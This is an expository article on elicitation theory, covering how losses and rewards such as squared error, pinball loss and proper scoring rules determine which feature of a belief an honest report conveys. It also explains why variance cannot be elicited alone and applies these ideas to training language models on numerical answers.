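# Which features of a model's beliefs a reward can elicit

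## What it means for a reward to elicit a belief

Elicitation theory, a part of statistics and economics, studies how to score or pay forecasters so that telling the truth is their best option. It began with weather forecasts, but it also applies to machine learning, because developers shape a model's behaviour with numerical losses and rewards. A developer who wants a model to report its uncertainty honestly has to choose a formula for scoring its reports, and that choice determines which parts of the uncertainty an honest answer can convey. An average is easy to elicit, but no formula can elicit certain other quantities, such as the variance, if the model reports that quantity alone.

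### One number for an uncertain cost

Suppose a homeowner asks a model what a roof repair will cost, and the model must answer with a single number, in thousands of dollars. When the bill arrives months later, a formula computes the model's reward from the answer and the bill alone, without using the model's reasoning or the odds it had in mind. Say the model gives a 40% chance to a cost of 10, a 30% chance to 20, and a 30% chance to 60, which is the cost if the timbers have rotted.

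The model's best answer depends on the reward. The average of this distribution is 28, the middle value (the median) is 20, and the most likely value is 10. All three are honest summaries. The answer that earns the most on average is 28 if the reward falls with the square of the error, and 20 if it falls with the size of the error. If the model is rewarded only for predicting the bill exactly, it should answer 10.

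The model's *belief* is the probability distribution it assigns to an outcome not yet seen. A *feature* is anything computed from a distribution, such as its mean or variance, and is also called a "property" or "functional" in the literature. A *loss* is a number computed from the report and the outcome, with lower values better, and a *reward* is a loss with its sign reversed. The *expected loss* of a report is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by the belief. Adding a constant to the loss, or multiplying it by a positive constant, does not change which report has the lowest expected loss.

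Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the definitions on which the rest depends. Write S(x, Y) for the loss when the report is x and the outcome is Y, and T(F) for the value of the feature under the belief F. The loss is *consistent* for the feature if, under every belief in the class considered,

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every report x,

where E is the average under F. It is *strictly consistent* if the two sides are equal only when x is itself the true value. A feature is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it.

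The definition needs the word "strictly" because otherwise a fixed reward that ignores the report would count as eliciting every feature. The condition has to hold under every belief considered because the designer does not know the model's belief in advance, and so cannot tell whether a formula that rewards honesty only for some beliefs would reward it for this model.

Squared error passes the test for the mean. Let m be the mean of Y under the belief. Then

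E[(x − Y)²] = E[((x − m) + (m − Y))²]

= (x − m)² + 2(x − m)·E[m − Y] + E[(m − Y)²]

= (x − m)² + variance of Y.

The middle term vanishes because m − Y averages to zero. The variance does not depend on the report, so the reporter controls only (x − m)², which is zero at x = m and positive everywhere else. In the roof example the variance is 456, so reporting 28 has an expected loss of 456, reporting 20 has 520 and reporting 10 has 780. The lowest expected loss achievable under a belief is called the *Bayes risk*, which here is 456. The argument needs a finite variance, because otherwise every report has an infinite expected loss and they all tie.

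A mismatch between feature and loss can make scores very misleading. Gneiting showed this by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scoring four forecasters on them. The statistician knew the process and always reported the true mean for the day. The optimist always said 5, and the pessimist always said 0.05. The fourth forecaster knew both the process and the loss, and tailored each report to the loss.

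| Average loss | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Tailored reports | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Under absolute error, a man who says 0.05 every day narrowly beats a statistician who reports the true mean, because absolute error rewards reporting the median. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either disclose the loss beforehand or name the feature wanted and then use a loss consistent for it. The same applies to a model in training. Even if the prompt calls for a "best estimate", the reward determines which number scores best.

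### Probabilities and whole distributions

The probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Squared error elicits the mean, so it also elicits this probability. For a stated probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the loss (p − y)² is called the Brier score.

If a model believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports 70%, its Brier loss is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for other reports. It also shows the log score, whose loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

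| Report, when the belief is 70% | Brier loss if rain | Brier loss if dry | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Both columns of expected losses are lowest at the honest report. Under the Brier score, overstating or understating the belief by 20 points adds 0.04 to the expected loss, the square of the distance between report and belief. Under the log score, overstating by 20 points adds nearly twice as much as understating by 20 points, and false certainty adds an unlimited amount. The log score has its minimum at the honest report because, for a belief b and a report p, the slope of the expected loss is −b/p + (1 − b)/(1 − p), which is negative below p = b, zero at p = b and positive above it.

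When the report is a whole distribution, the corresponding term is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the reported distribution equals the believed one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses this loss form. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) instead defines the rule as a reward to maximise, so the sign is reversed. For a yes-or-no event, the distribution is determined by a single number, and the Brier and log scores above are both strictly proper.

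Many sensible-looking rewards are not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report is not the only one that maximizes expected reward. For example, the linear score rewards a forecaster with the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If they believe an event is 70% likely, reporting a probability of p gives an expected reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. An honest report earns 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery single out this rule as improper despite its intuitive appeal. They also discuss the zero-one score, which gives a reward only if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster with a 70% belief can expect the same reward from any report above 50%.

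With more than two outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, which matters a good deal for language models. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazilian win and 50% to a draw. Another gave 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. They get the same log score because both gave the win 50%, but their Brier scores differ because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster spread the remaining probability.

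A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) sets out, raises the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. The usual name for the loss is cross-entropy, and it is the log score: a network that gave the actual token a probability of 2% incurs a loss of 3.9. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain why this rule dominates. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a score that depends on the probabilities of all of them is hopeless to compute, and the log score is the only strictly proper rule that needs just the one observed. (They get round the obstacle by applying other rules token by token.)

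The most common way of training language models already rewards honest probabilities, but only about text. A model could correctly predict how often "Sydney" follows "The capital of Australia is" on the web and still give a different probability to Sydney being the capital.

### What the theorem does and does not establish

All of this proves that certain rewards make honesty optimal. It does not prove that training finds the optimum.

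Strict propriety guarantees that the honest report has the best expected score, but not by how much, so training that stops at a nearly best score can stop some way from the honest report. Shao and colleagues considered a case with 100 possible labels, in which the best report puts 90.1% on the correct label and 0.1% on each of the others. Under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, that report scores 0.9011 in expectation, while putting 100% on the correct label scores 0.9010. The Brier score, in the reward form they use, separates the two a little better, at 0.8119 against 0.8020. They observed that, in practice, training could ignore the small probabilities altogether when the loss was this flat near its best point. The log score avoids this problem because the 100% report scores minus infinity in expectation.

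People also fail to give the reports that would maximise their expected reward. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied reports about a probability that participants already knew, under a scoring rule designed to reward truthful reports even from people who dislike risk. Clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40%. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises results from Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared such mechanisms with simply asking people online. The results suggest that the mechanisms' theoretical advantage does not always produce better data. These experiments are a weak guide to gradient descent, but they show that people's behaviour can differ greatly from what a correct theorem recommends.

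The theorem also doesn't establish that a network has a belief to report. The proof assumes an agent who already believes some distribution and shows what that agent should report. Waghmare and Ziegel also interpret the same inequality without a believer. If the distribution that generated the data replaces the agent's belief, minimising the average loss becomes a method of estimation. This second reading literally describes training. The report with the lowest loss is then the distribution of outcomes that follow a given input in the training data. Calling the network's output a report of its belief adds a claim about the network itself, perhaps that it holds an estimate which also guides its other behaviour. That may well be true of a particular model, but the evidence has to come from studying the model, since the scoring rule would have the same optimum either way.

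Even the claim about optimal honesty rests on standing assumptions, whose failures in real training come up later.

- The reporter maximises expected reward. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, state this openly as the rationale for the whole set-up. An agent who treats a 70% chance as if it were 60% will report something other than its belief, a distortion that *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* analyses.
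- Someone later observes the outcome, and the reward depends on it. Where nobody can ever check the truth, the designer needs a different kind of method, such as the one Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, built on comparing respondents' answers with their predictions of one another's.
- The report does not change the outcome, or which outcome anyone gets to see. Chen and Kash use the example of a television network that asks how many viewers each of two shows would draw and then airs only one of them.

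### Where the theory comes from

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". His *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed the quadratic score to prevent this and tried it on ten forecasts of rain. The forecasts scored 0.19, while repeating the true frequency of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (His scale runs from 0 (best) to 2, twice the modern one for yes-or-no events.) John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a broad consensus across disciplines that scoring rules for probabilities should be proper.

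In a 1971 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage treated probabilities and expected values together and characterised the losses that elicit a mean. Sono (2006) reports in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* that the paper drew on at least ten years of discussion with Bruno de Finetti and appeared a month after Savage's death.

Kent Osband extended the question from means to features in general in 1985, in work he never published. He also studied problems close to the roof estimate. Reichelstein and Osband (1984), in *Incentives in government contracts*, had already reached results similar to Savage's, and Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, asked how to pay for a truthful forecast of a mean when the forecaster must also spend effort to make it more precise. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting (2011) brought this work together and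 classified familiar features by whether a reward can elicit them. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but expected shortfall, the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases, is not.

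## Means, quantiles and expectiles

A model can honestly report a mean, a quantile or an expectile as a single number, and statisticians know essentially every loss that elicits each one. To illustrate all three, suppose a model believes that a repair will cost 10 with probability 0.40, 100 with probability 0.15, and nothing with probability 0.45, because a warranty may cover it.

### Means

The mean cost is 0.45 × 0 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 19. Squared error elicits it, as the first section showed. Calculus gives the same result in a form that also applies to the other features. At a report x, the slope of the expected squared error is 2(x − E[Y]), which is zero only at x = 19. The expression x − y is an *identification function* for the mean, a function of report and outcome whose expected value is zero exactly when the report is right.

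Kent Osband showed how to find losses from identification functions, a method Gneiting calls Osband's principle. For any belief with two possible outcomes, the expected slope of the loss and the expected identification function are both zero at the right report. The slopes at the two outcomes must therefore have the same ratio as the identification function's values there. Since this holds for every pair of outcomes, the slope of a smooth loss must equal the identification function times a factor that depends only on the report. Integrating the slope gives the loss.

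For the mean, the recipe produces the *Bregman losses*. To build one, pick a convex function φ (one that curves upwards) and write φ′ for its slope. The loss is then

S(x, y) = φ(y) − [φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x)].

The loss φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) is the gap at the outcome y between φ and its tangent at the report x. Reporting x instead of the mean m raises the expected loss by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x), the same gap measured at m. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this increase is never negative, and if φ is strictly convex it is zero only at x = m. Savage showed in 1971 that, given some smoothness and a loss of zero for a perfect report, only losses of this form make the mean the best report.

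Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive reports, φ(x) = x log x gives the loss y log(y/x) − y + x. Under squared error, reporting 10 or 28 instead of the mean, 19, adds 81 to the expected loss. Under the second loss, reporting 10 adds 3.2 and reporting 28 adds only 1.6, yet 19 is still the best report. A loss can therefore penalize errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other without biasing the report. The Brier and log scores for yes-or-no events are also Bregman losses, because the probability of an event is a mean.

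### Quantiles

The α-quantile is, roughly, the value that the outcome has a chance α of not exceeding. There may be no such value when individual outcomes have positive probability, so more precisely, x is an α-quantile if the chance of an outcome below x is at most α and the chance of an outcome at or below x is at least α. The repair costs at most 0 with probability 0.45, at most 10 with probability 0.85, and at most 100 with certainty. The median, or 0.5-quantile, is therefore 10, and the 0.9-quantile is 100.

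The usual loss for a quantile is the *pinball loss*:

α(y − x) if the outcome is above the report,

(1 − α)(x − y) if it is at or below the report.

At α = 0.5 this is half the absolute error. At α = 0.9, each unit of underestimation costs nine times as much as a unit of overestimation. Raising the report slightly adds to the loss at a rate of 1 − α if the outcome is at or below it and saves α if the outcome is above it. Writing F(x) for the chance of an outcome of at most x, the slope of the expected loss is

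(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

For the 0.9-quantile of the repair cost, the slope of the expected loss is −0.45 between 0 and 10, −0.05 between 10 and 100, and +0.10 beyond 100, so the expected loss is lowest at 100. For the median, the slope is −0.05 just below 10 and +0.35 just above it, so the expected loss is lowest at 10.

If α were exactly 0.85, the slope between 10 and 100 would be zero and every report in that range would score the same. By definition, the quantile is then the whole range, so the pinball loss still counts as strictly consistent.

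The losses for the α-quantile are exactly the *generalised piecewise linear* losses, which apply the pinball loss after a change of scale. They have the form (1{y ≤ x} − α)(g(x) − g(y)), where g is an increasing function and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below the report x and 0 otherwise. Any increasing g works because quantiles depend only on the order of the outcomes. For example, the logarithm of the median price is the median of the logarithms, whereas averaging the logarithms of several different prices and converting the result back gives less than the average price.

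Because a quantile depends only on the order of outcomes, it may not change when the worst outcome gets worse. If the worst repair cost 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise from 19 to 154, but the median would still be 10. A quantile can also jump when probabilities change slightly. If the chance of the worst repair fell from 0.15 to 0.09, and the chance of a cost of 10 rose by the same amount, the 0.9-quantile would drop from 100 to 10. Banks nevertheless widely use quantiles to measure risk, under the name value-at-risk.

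### Expectiles

Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987. An expectile is to the mean what a quantile is to the median. Its usual loss is squared error with different weights on the two sides:

τ(y − x)² if the outcome is above the report,

(1 − τ)(x − y)² if it is at or below the report.

The slope of the expected loss is zero when

τ × (average excess above x) = (1 − τ) × (average shortfall below x).

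Both averages run over all cases, with a case on the other side of x counting as zero. At τ = 0.5 the two sides balance and the expectile is the mean. For the 0.9-expectile of the repair cost, try a value of x between 10 and 100:

0.9 × 0.15 × (100 − x) = 0.1 × [0.45x + 0.40(x − 10)]

13.5 − 0.135x = 0.085x − 0.4

x = 13.9 / 0.22 ≈ 63.2.

Outcomes fall short of the 0.9-expectile by nine times as much, on average, as they exceed it. Here the average shortfall is 49.7 and the average excess is 5.5. A contractor who agreed to do the repair for a fixed price of 63.2, the 0.9-expectile, would make nine times as much on cheap jobs as they lost on expensive ones. The 0.9-expectile is also the mean of the outcomes when every outcome above it is counted nine times.

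Gneiting proved that the full class of losses for expectiles consists of Bregman losses multiplied by the same pair of weights, τ and 1 − τ. Like a mean, an expectile depends on the size of every outcome. If the worst repair cost 1,000, the 0.9-expectile would be about 615. An expectile also changes gradually where a quantile would jump. However, it is much harder to explain than a quantile, which can be described as "a 90% chance of costing no more than this".

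### How the loss decides what a number means

The next table gives the expected loss for four reports about the repair. Each column has its lowest value in a different row.

| Report | Absolute error | Squared error | Pinball, α = 0.9 | Asymmetric squared, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (median) | 18.0 | 1,260 | 12.6 | 1,098 |
| 19 (mean) | 24.3 | 1,179 | 12.2 | 905 |
| 63.2 (0.9-expectile) | 55.2 | 3,131 | 9.9 | 476 |
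| 100 (0.9-quantile) | 81.0 | 7,740 | 8.1 | 774 |

All four reports are truthful and come from the same belief. The loss determines which feature of that belief the model reports. Suppose a developer trains a model on absolute error and a manager uses it to budget for 1,000 repairs like this one. The model reports 10 each time, so the manager sets aside 10,000, but the expected bill is 19,000. The reports are correct medians, which the manager mistook for averages.

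Weighting the errors can also change which feature of the model's beliefs the loss elicits. A developer who cares most about expensive repairs might multiply each squared error by the actual cost, giving the loss y(x − y)². Setting the slope of its expected value to zero gives x = E[Y²]/E[Y], which is 1,540/19, so the best answer moves from 19 to about 81. This is a *ratio of expectations*, E[r(Y)]/E[s(Y)]. Such ratios are elicitable whenever s is positive and the expectations are finite, with x·s(y) − r(y) as the identification function. The best answer moves because the weight depends on the outcome. A weight that depends only on what the model knows before it answers, such as the type of building, does not change the best answer to any question.

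The absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, includes a weight of this kind. Dividing by the outcome y gives small outcomes more influence, so the best report is the median of the distribution reweighted by 1/y. The roof in the first section might cost 10, 20 or 60, with a median of 20 and a mean of 28. Under percentage error the best report is 10, with an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the median and 1.00 for the mean.

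In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist, who always reported 0.05, could narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error because the distribution was skewed. Each day's asset value was its true mean multiplied by the square of a standard normal variable, so its median was only 0.455 times its mean. Under percentage error, the pessimist had an average loss of about 14,000, against 258,000 for the statistician and 1,396,000 for the optimist. Reporting 0.0000000001 did best, with an average loss of 1.00. A report near zero is never wrong by more than 100% of the outcome, while a sensible report is wrong by an enormous percentage whenever the outcome is tiny. Under any Bregman loss, by contrast, nobody could have expected to beat the statistician.

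In a 2007 survey of businesses that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used percentage error to judge forecasts and 9% used squared error. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using both measures, although no single estimate is generally best under both.

### Numbers from language models

A language model writes a number as text, so its belief about a cost takes the form of probabilities over strings of digits. The usual answer is the likeliest string, or an approximation made by choosing the likeliest token at each step. The likeliest string has the best chance of being an exact match, but it can have a large squared error. For the repair, a perfectly trained model would answer 0, with an expected squared error of 1,540 instead of the 1,179 it could get by answering 19. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*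 (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that if possible answers run from 0 to N, the likeliest answer can be N/2 away from the mean even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

One remedy is to change how a model's answer is read off without changing the model itself. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) drew 16 answers to each question from three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, and took their mean when the test used squared error and their median when it used absolute error. For rating how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, the root mean squared error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 in the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 in the largest. For predicting a reviewer's star rating, the absolute error fell from 0.495 to 0.474 in the smallest and from 0.294 to 0.291 in the largest. The gains are modest and tend to shrink as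 models grow, in some cases because the larger models' answers vary less. The means and medians also gave extra weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability, which would be unnecessary if its probabilities were accurate. Drawing many answers requires more computation for each prediction, as *RELISH* (2026) also points out.

Averaging the answers cannot help much if the probabilities are poor. The usual fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy, treats numbers as labels. If the true value is 1, it penalizes probability placed on 1,000 no more than the same probability placed on 100, although the first shifts the mean much further. The 2025 paper therefore introduces RAFT, a method that fine-tunes a model on the squared error of its average answer, with each candidate number weighted by the probability the model gives it. The table shows results for predicting the star ratings of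 personal-care products with two sizes of Google's Gemma-2.

| Training and reading of the answer | Error, 2 billion parameters | Error, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, likeliest answer | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Cross-entropy, likeliest answer | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Cross-entropy, mean answer | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Separate numerical output, squared error | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RAFT | 0.49 | 0.47 |

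Most of the improvement comes from training on squared error, since a separate numerical output attached to the network and trained on that error does nearly as well as RAFT. On reviews of wireless products, taking the mean after cross-entropy training raised the larger model's error from 0.78 to 0.86, as one would expect if fine-tuning had left the probabilities inaccurate.

Song and Bahri (2025) view cross-entropy more favourably in *Decoding-Based Regression*. On standard regression tasks, they found that outputs trained with it performed as well as ordinary numerical outputs and could also represent whole distributions. The two results are compatible. Cross-entropy is the log score, so a model that reaches its optimum has the right distribution and therefore the right mean, but how close training gets to that optimum will vary from task to task.

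RAFT's loss depends on the model's probabilities only through the mean they imply, a drawback that error figures do not show. For the repair, a model could put 81% on a cost of 0 and 19% on a cost of 100 and do exactly as well as one with the true probabilities, because both have a mean of 19. After this kind of training, there is no reason to read the probabilities as a belief about anything except the mean.

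The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to grade other models' answers, with human or GPT-4 grades as the reference. The standard reward, 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, treats a 4 as no better than a 1 when the right grade is 5. But replacing it with the squared error of the most likely grade did not help. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation with the reference grades was 0.632 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they started from, 0.641 after training on exact matches and 0.634 after training on squared error. When the most likely grade was 5, the model received the same reward whether it gave that grade a probability of 0.8 or 0.9.

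Their own method applies squared error to the average grade under the model's probabilities, and it reached a correlation of 0.679. It also adds a log score for the correct grade; without that, the correlation was 0.660. The two parts are compatible because the true distribution optimizes the expected log score, and its mean minimizes the expected squared error. Correlation can miss errors of scale, since halving every predicted grade would leave it unchanged, but the root mean squared error also fell, from 1.10 to 0.97.

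If the reward goes to each sampled number separately, squared error has a further effect. Let P be the number the model samples, Y the outcome and m the mean of Y. When P and Y are independent,

E[(P − Y)²] = (E[P] − m)² + variance of P + variance of Y.

The model can lower its expected loss by giving the same answer every time. If it sampled repair costs from its belief, its expected loss would be 2,358, twice the 1,179 it would get by always answering 19. But if it always answered 19, anyone who judged its uncertainty by the spread of its answers would find none.

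Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, addressed this by scoring 12 sampled answers together. Their loss, the *continuous ranked probability score*, is the average distance from the answers to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of answers. It is a proper scoring rule for whole distributions. For the repair, honest sampling has an expected loss of 13.95 in the limit of many samples, while always saying 10 has an expected loss of 18. With only 12 samples, the formula slightly undervalues spread because the pairs include each answer paired with itself. Each answer is then rewarded by how much it improves the set's score. If the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, then 4 and 8 each get 0.36, while 3 gets only 0.11. The 8 is furthest from the truth, but it is the only answer above it.

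The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five datasets of computer programs and molecules. They built ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, after applying the same correction to the spread for every method. The share of ranges that contained the truth differed from 90% by 42 percentage points with squared error on each answer, 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3 points with the joint score. The joint score also made the average of the answers more accurate. For predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, its root mean squared error was 0.776, compared with 0.822 under the squared-error reward. The right mean is already optimal under squared error, so this gain must come from how training proceeds, perhaps because varied answers give the model more to learn from.

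Another way to get a distribution is to ask for many quantiles at once. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) gave Mistral-7B 200 numerical outputs, one per quantile, and trained them with the pinball loss. Adding up pinball losses over closely spaced levels approximates the continuous ranked probability score. Compared with a version of the model that had one output trained on squared error, the median output reduced the average percentage error from 20.8% to 16.9% for Amazon products, from 9.8% to 6.3% for used cars and from 24.0% to 21.2% for boats.

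Vedula and colleagues conclude that the median of the predicted distribution is a better estimate than the direct prediction. Their measures cannot show that it is a better estimate of the average price, because percentage error favours a median weighted towards low prices. They also trained on the logarithms of prices, so the direct prediction estimated the average logarithm, which converts back to a price below the average. If the logarithms are roughly symmetric, that price is close to the median, and both versions were estimating nearly the same quantity. The improvement would then have to come from easier learning. They suggest this could happen because the pinball loss is less sensitive to outliers and because learning the other quantiles may steady the estimate of the median.

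The pinball loss can also help predict a model's answers before it writes anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, 2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the mean, median and other quantiles of those continuations from the model's internal activity. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's mean answer with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. Predicted and actual spreads also agreed closely. The loss compared the probes' predictions with Llama's own answers, so an accurate probe predicts those answers, whether or not they are right.

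## The test a feature must pass, and why variance fails it

A feature is elicitable if at least one loss elicits it, so proving that a feature is not elicitable requires ruling out every possible loss. Osband found a test that does this without checking losses one by one. If two beliefs share a value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of those beliefs must have that value too. Variance fails this test, so no reward can elicit variance alone.

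### Mixing two beliefs

Take two beliefs P and Q, and suppose someone thinks P is right with probability λ and Q with probability 1 − λ. Their overall belief is a *mixture*, which gives each outcome the weighted average of its probabilities under P and Q. The expected loss of a report x is then a weighted average as well:

expected loss under the mixture = λ · E_P[S(x, Y)] + (1 − λ) · E_Q[S(x, Y)].

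Suppose a report t is the single best report under P and also under Q. Any other report has a higher expected loss than t under both P and Q, so the weighted average of its two losses is also higher. Therefore t is also the single best report under the mixture.

If the loss elicits a feature, the feature's true value is always the one best report. If two beliefs share the value t, every mixture of them must then also have the value t. So the *level set* of t, the set of all distributions with that value, must be *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) proves the same for features that can have several values at once, such as quantiles. For example, if 10 is a median of both P and Q, it is also a median of every mixture of them.

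Now consider the variance of a repair cost. A model that is certain the repair will cost 0 has a belief with variance 0, and so does a model that is certain it will cost 10. If a model gives each of these costs a 50% chance, the mean is 5, every outcome is 5 away from it, and the variance is 25. A loss that elicited the variance would have to satisfy

S(0, 0) < S(25, 0), because 0 is the right report when the cost is certainly 0, and

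S(0, 10) < S(25, 10), because 0 is the right report when the cost is certainly 10.

Averaging the two lines shows that the undecided model also does better by reporting 0 than by reporting its true variance, 25. This holds for every formula S, so no reward elicits the variance alone over a class of beliefs that contains these three.

The trouble does not come from the extreme certainty of the example. For any two beliefs with means m_P and m_Q,

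variance of the mixture = λ · (variance of P) + (1 − λ) · (variance of Q) + λ(1 − λ)(m_P − m_Q)².

The last term is the extra uncertainty about which belief is right. If both beliefs have variance 4, with means 0 and 10, their even mixture has variance 29. A level set of the variance is therefore not convex if it contains beliefs with different means. The standard deviation has the same level sets, so it fails too.

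### The picture with three outcomes

Frongillo and Kash's *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2018) illustrates the condition with a variable that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, with −1 and 1 at the ends of the base and 0 at the top. A point's height above the base gives the probability of 0. The mixtures of two beliefs are the points on the straight line between them, so a level set is convex if it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

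Beliefs with the same mean lie on a vertical line. These level sets must be convex because squared error elicits the mean.

Beliefs with the same squared mean usually lie on two separate vertical lines. For example, a squared mean of 0.25 can come from a mean of 0.5 or −0.5. A segment joining those two lines passes through beliefs with means between −0.5 and 0.5, whose squared means are less than 0.25.

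The variance gives curves. For this variable it equals the chance of an outcome other than 0, minus the squared mean, so

probability of 0 = 1 − variance − (mean)².

For a fixed variance, this equation describes an arch. The arch for a variance of 0.5 peaks in the middle of the triangle, where the probabilities are 25%, 50% and 25%, and meets the base at means of about −0.71 and 0.71. The straight line between those two points runs along the base, and the variance at its midpoint is 1. The level set for a variance of 0 is only the three corners.

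| Belief | Mean | Squared mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certainly 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared mean fails the test, but it is easy to elicit honestly by asking for the mean, scoring the answer with squared error, and then squaring the answer. The test only rules out a loss under which the squared mean itself is the unique best report. Squaring discards the sign of the mean, and without the sign a loss cannot reflect the direction in which the report is wrong.

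The same method cannot get the variance from the mean, because the mean does not determine it. A belief that is certain of 0 and a belief split evenly between −1 and 1 both have a mean of 0. Recovering the variance requires a second report, which a later section covers.

### When passing the test is enough

Convex level sets are necessary for elicitability, and for most features that take a continuous range of values, they are also sufficient. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* for the class of all beliefs with bounded probability densities, under two conditions. First, the feature must be continuous, so that a small change in the probabilities changes its value only slightly. Second, from any belief whose value is not at the end of the feature's range, it must be possible to raise or lower the value with an arbitrarily small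 change in the probabilities. Under these conditions, having convex level sets, having an identification function and being elicitable are equivalent.

For any value t, the proof separates the beliefs whose feature is below t from those whose feature is above it. If the feature is continuous with convex level sets, both groups are convex, so a flat boundary can separate them. In the triangle, this boundary is a straight line. The identification function V(t, y) describes the boundary by assigning a number to each outcome y, so that the expected value of V is zero for beliefs on the boundary, positive for beliefs with a feature below t, and negative for beliefs with a feature above t. For the mean, V(t, y) = t − y, so the boundary at t = 0.5 assigns 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to the outcomes −1, 0 and 1.

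Integrating V up to the report, with any positive weight, then gives a loss, as in Osband's principle. An earlier proof by Nicolas Lambert did not guarantee that V varied regularly enough with t to be integrated, and closing this gap took a different and much longer argument.

With this construction, the expected loss is lowest at the truth and has no other minimum where a report could get stuck. The expected value of V is negative for reports below the truth and positive for reports above it, so the expected loss falls steadily as the report approaches the truth from either side. This helps in training, although a network's parameters can still get stuck for other reasons.

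Without the theorem's conditions, convex level sets do not guarantee that a feature is elicitable. The most likely value, for example, has convex level sets but is not elicitable for continuous outcomes, as the next section explains. The theorem also does not extend to reports made of several numbers. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) showed that convex level sets are not sufficient in general for such reports.

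Features with finitely many values, such as "low", "medium" or "high" risk, must pass a stricter test, which Lambert found for cases where there are also finitely many outcomes. According to an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, a loss exists if and only if the level sets form a *power diagram*, a division of space into regions with straight boundaries. A map of which post office is nearest to each house is a special case.

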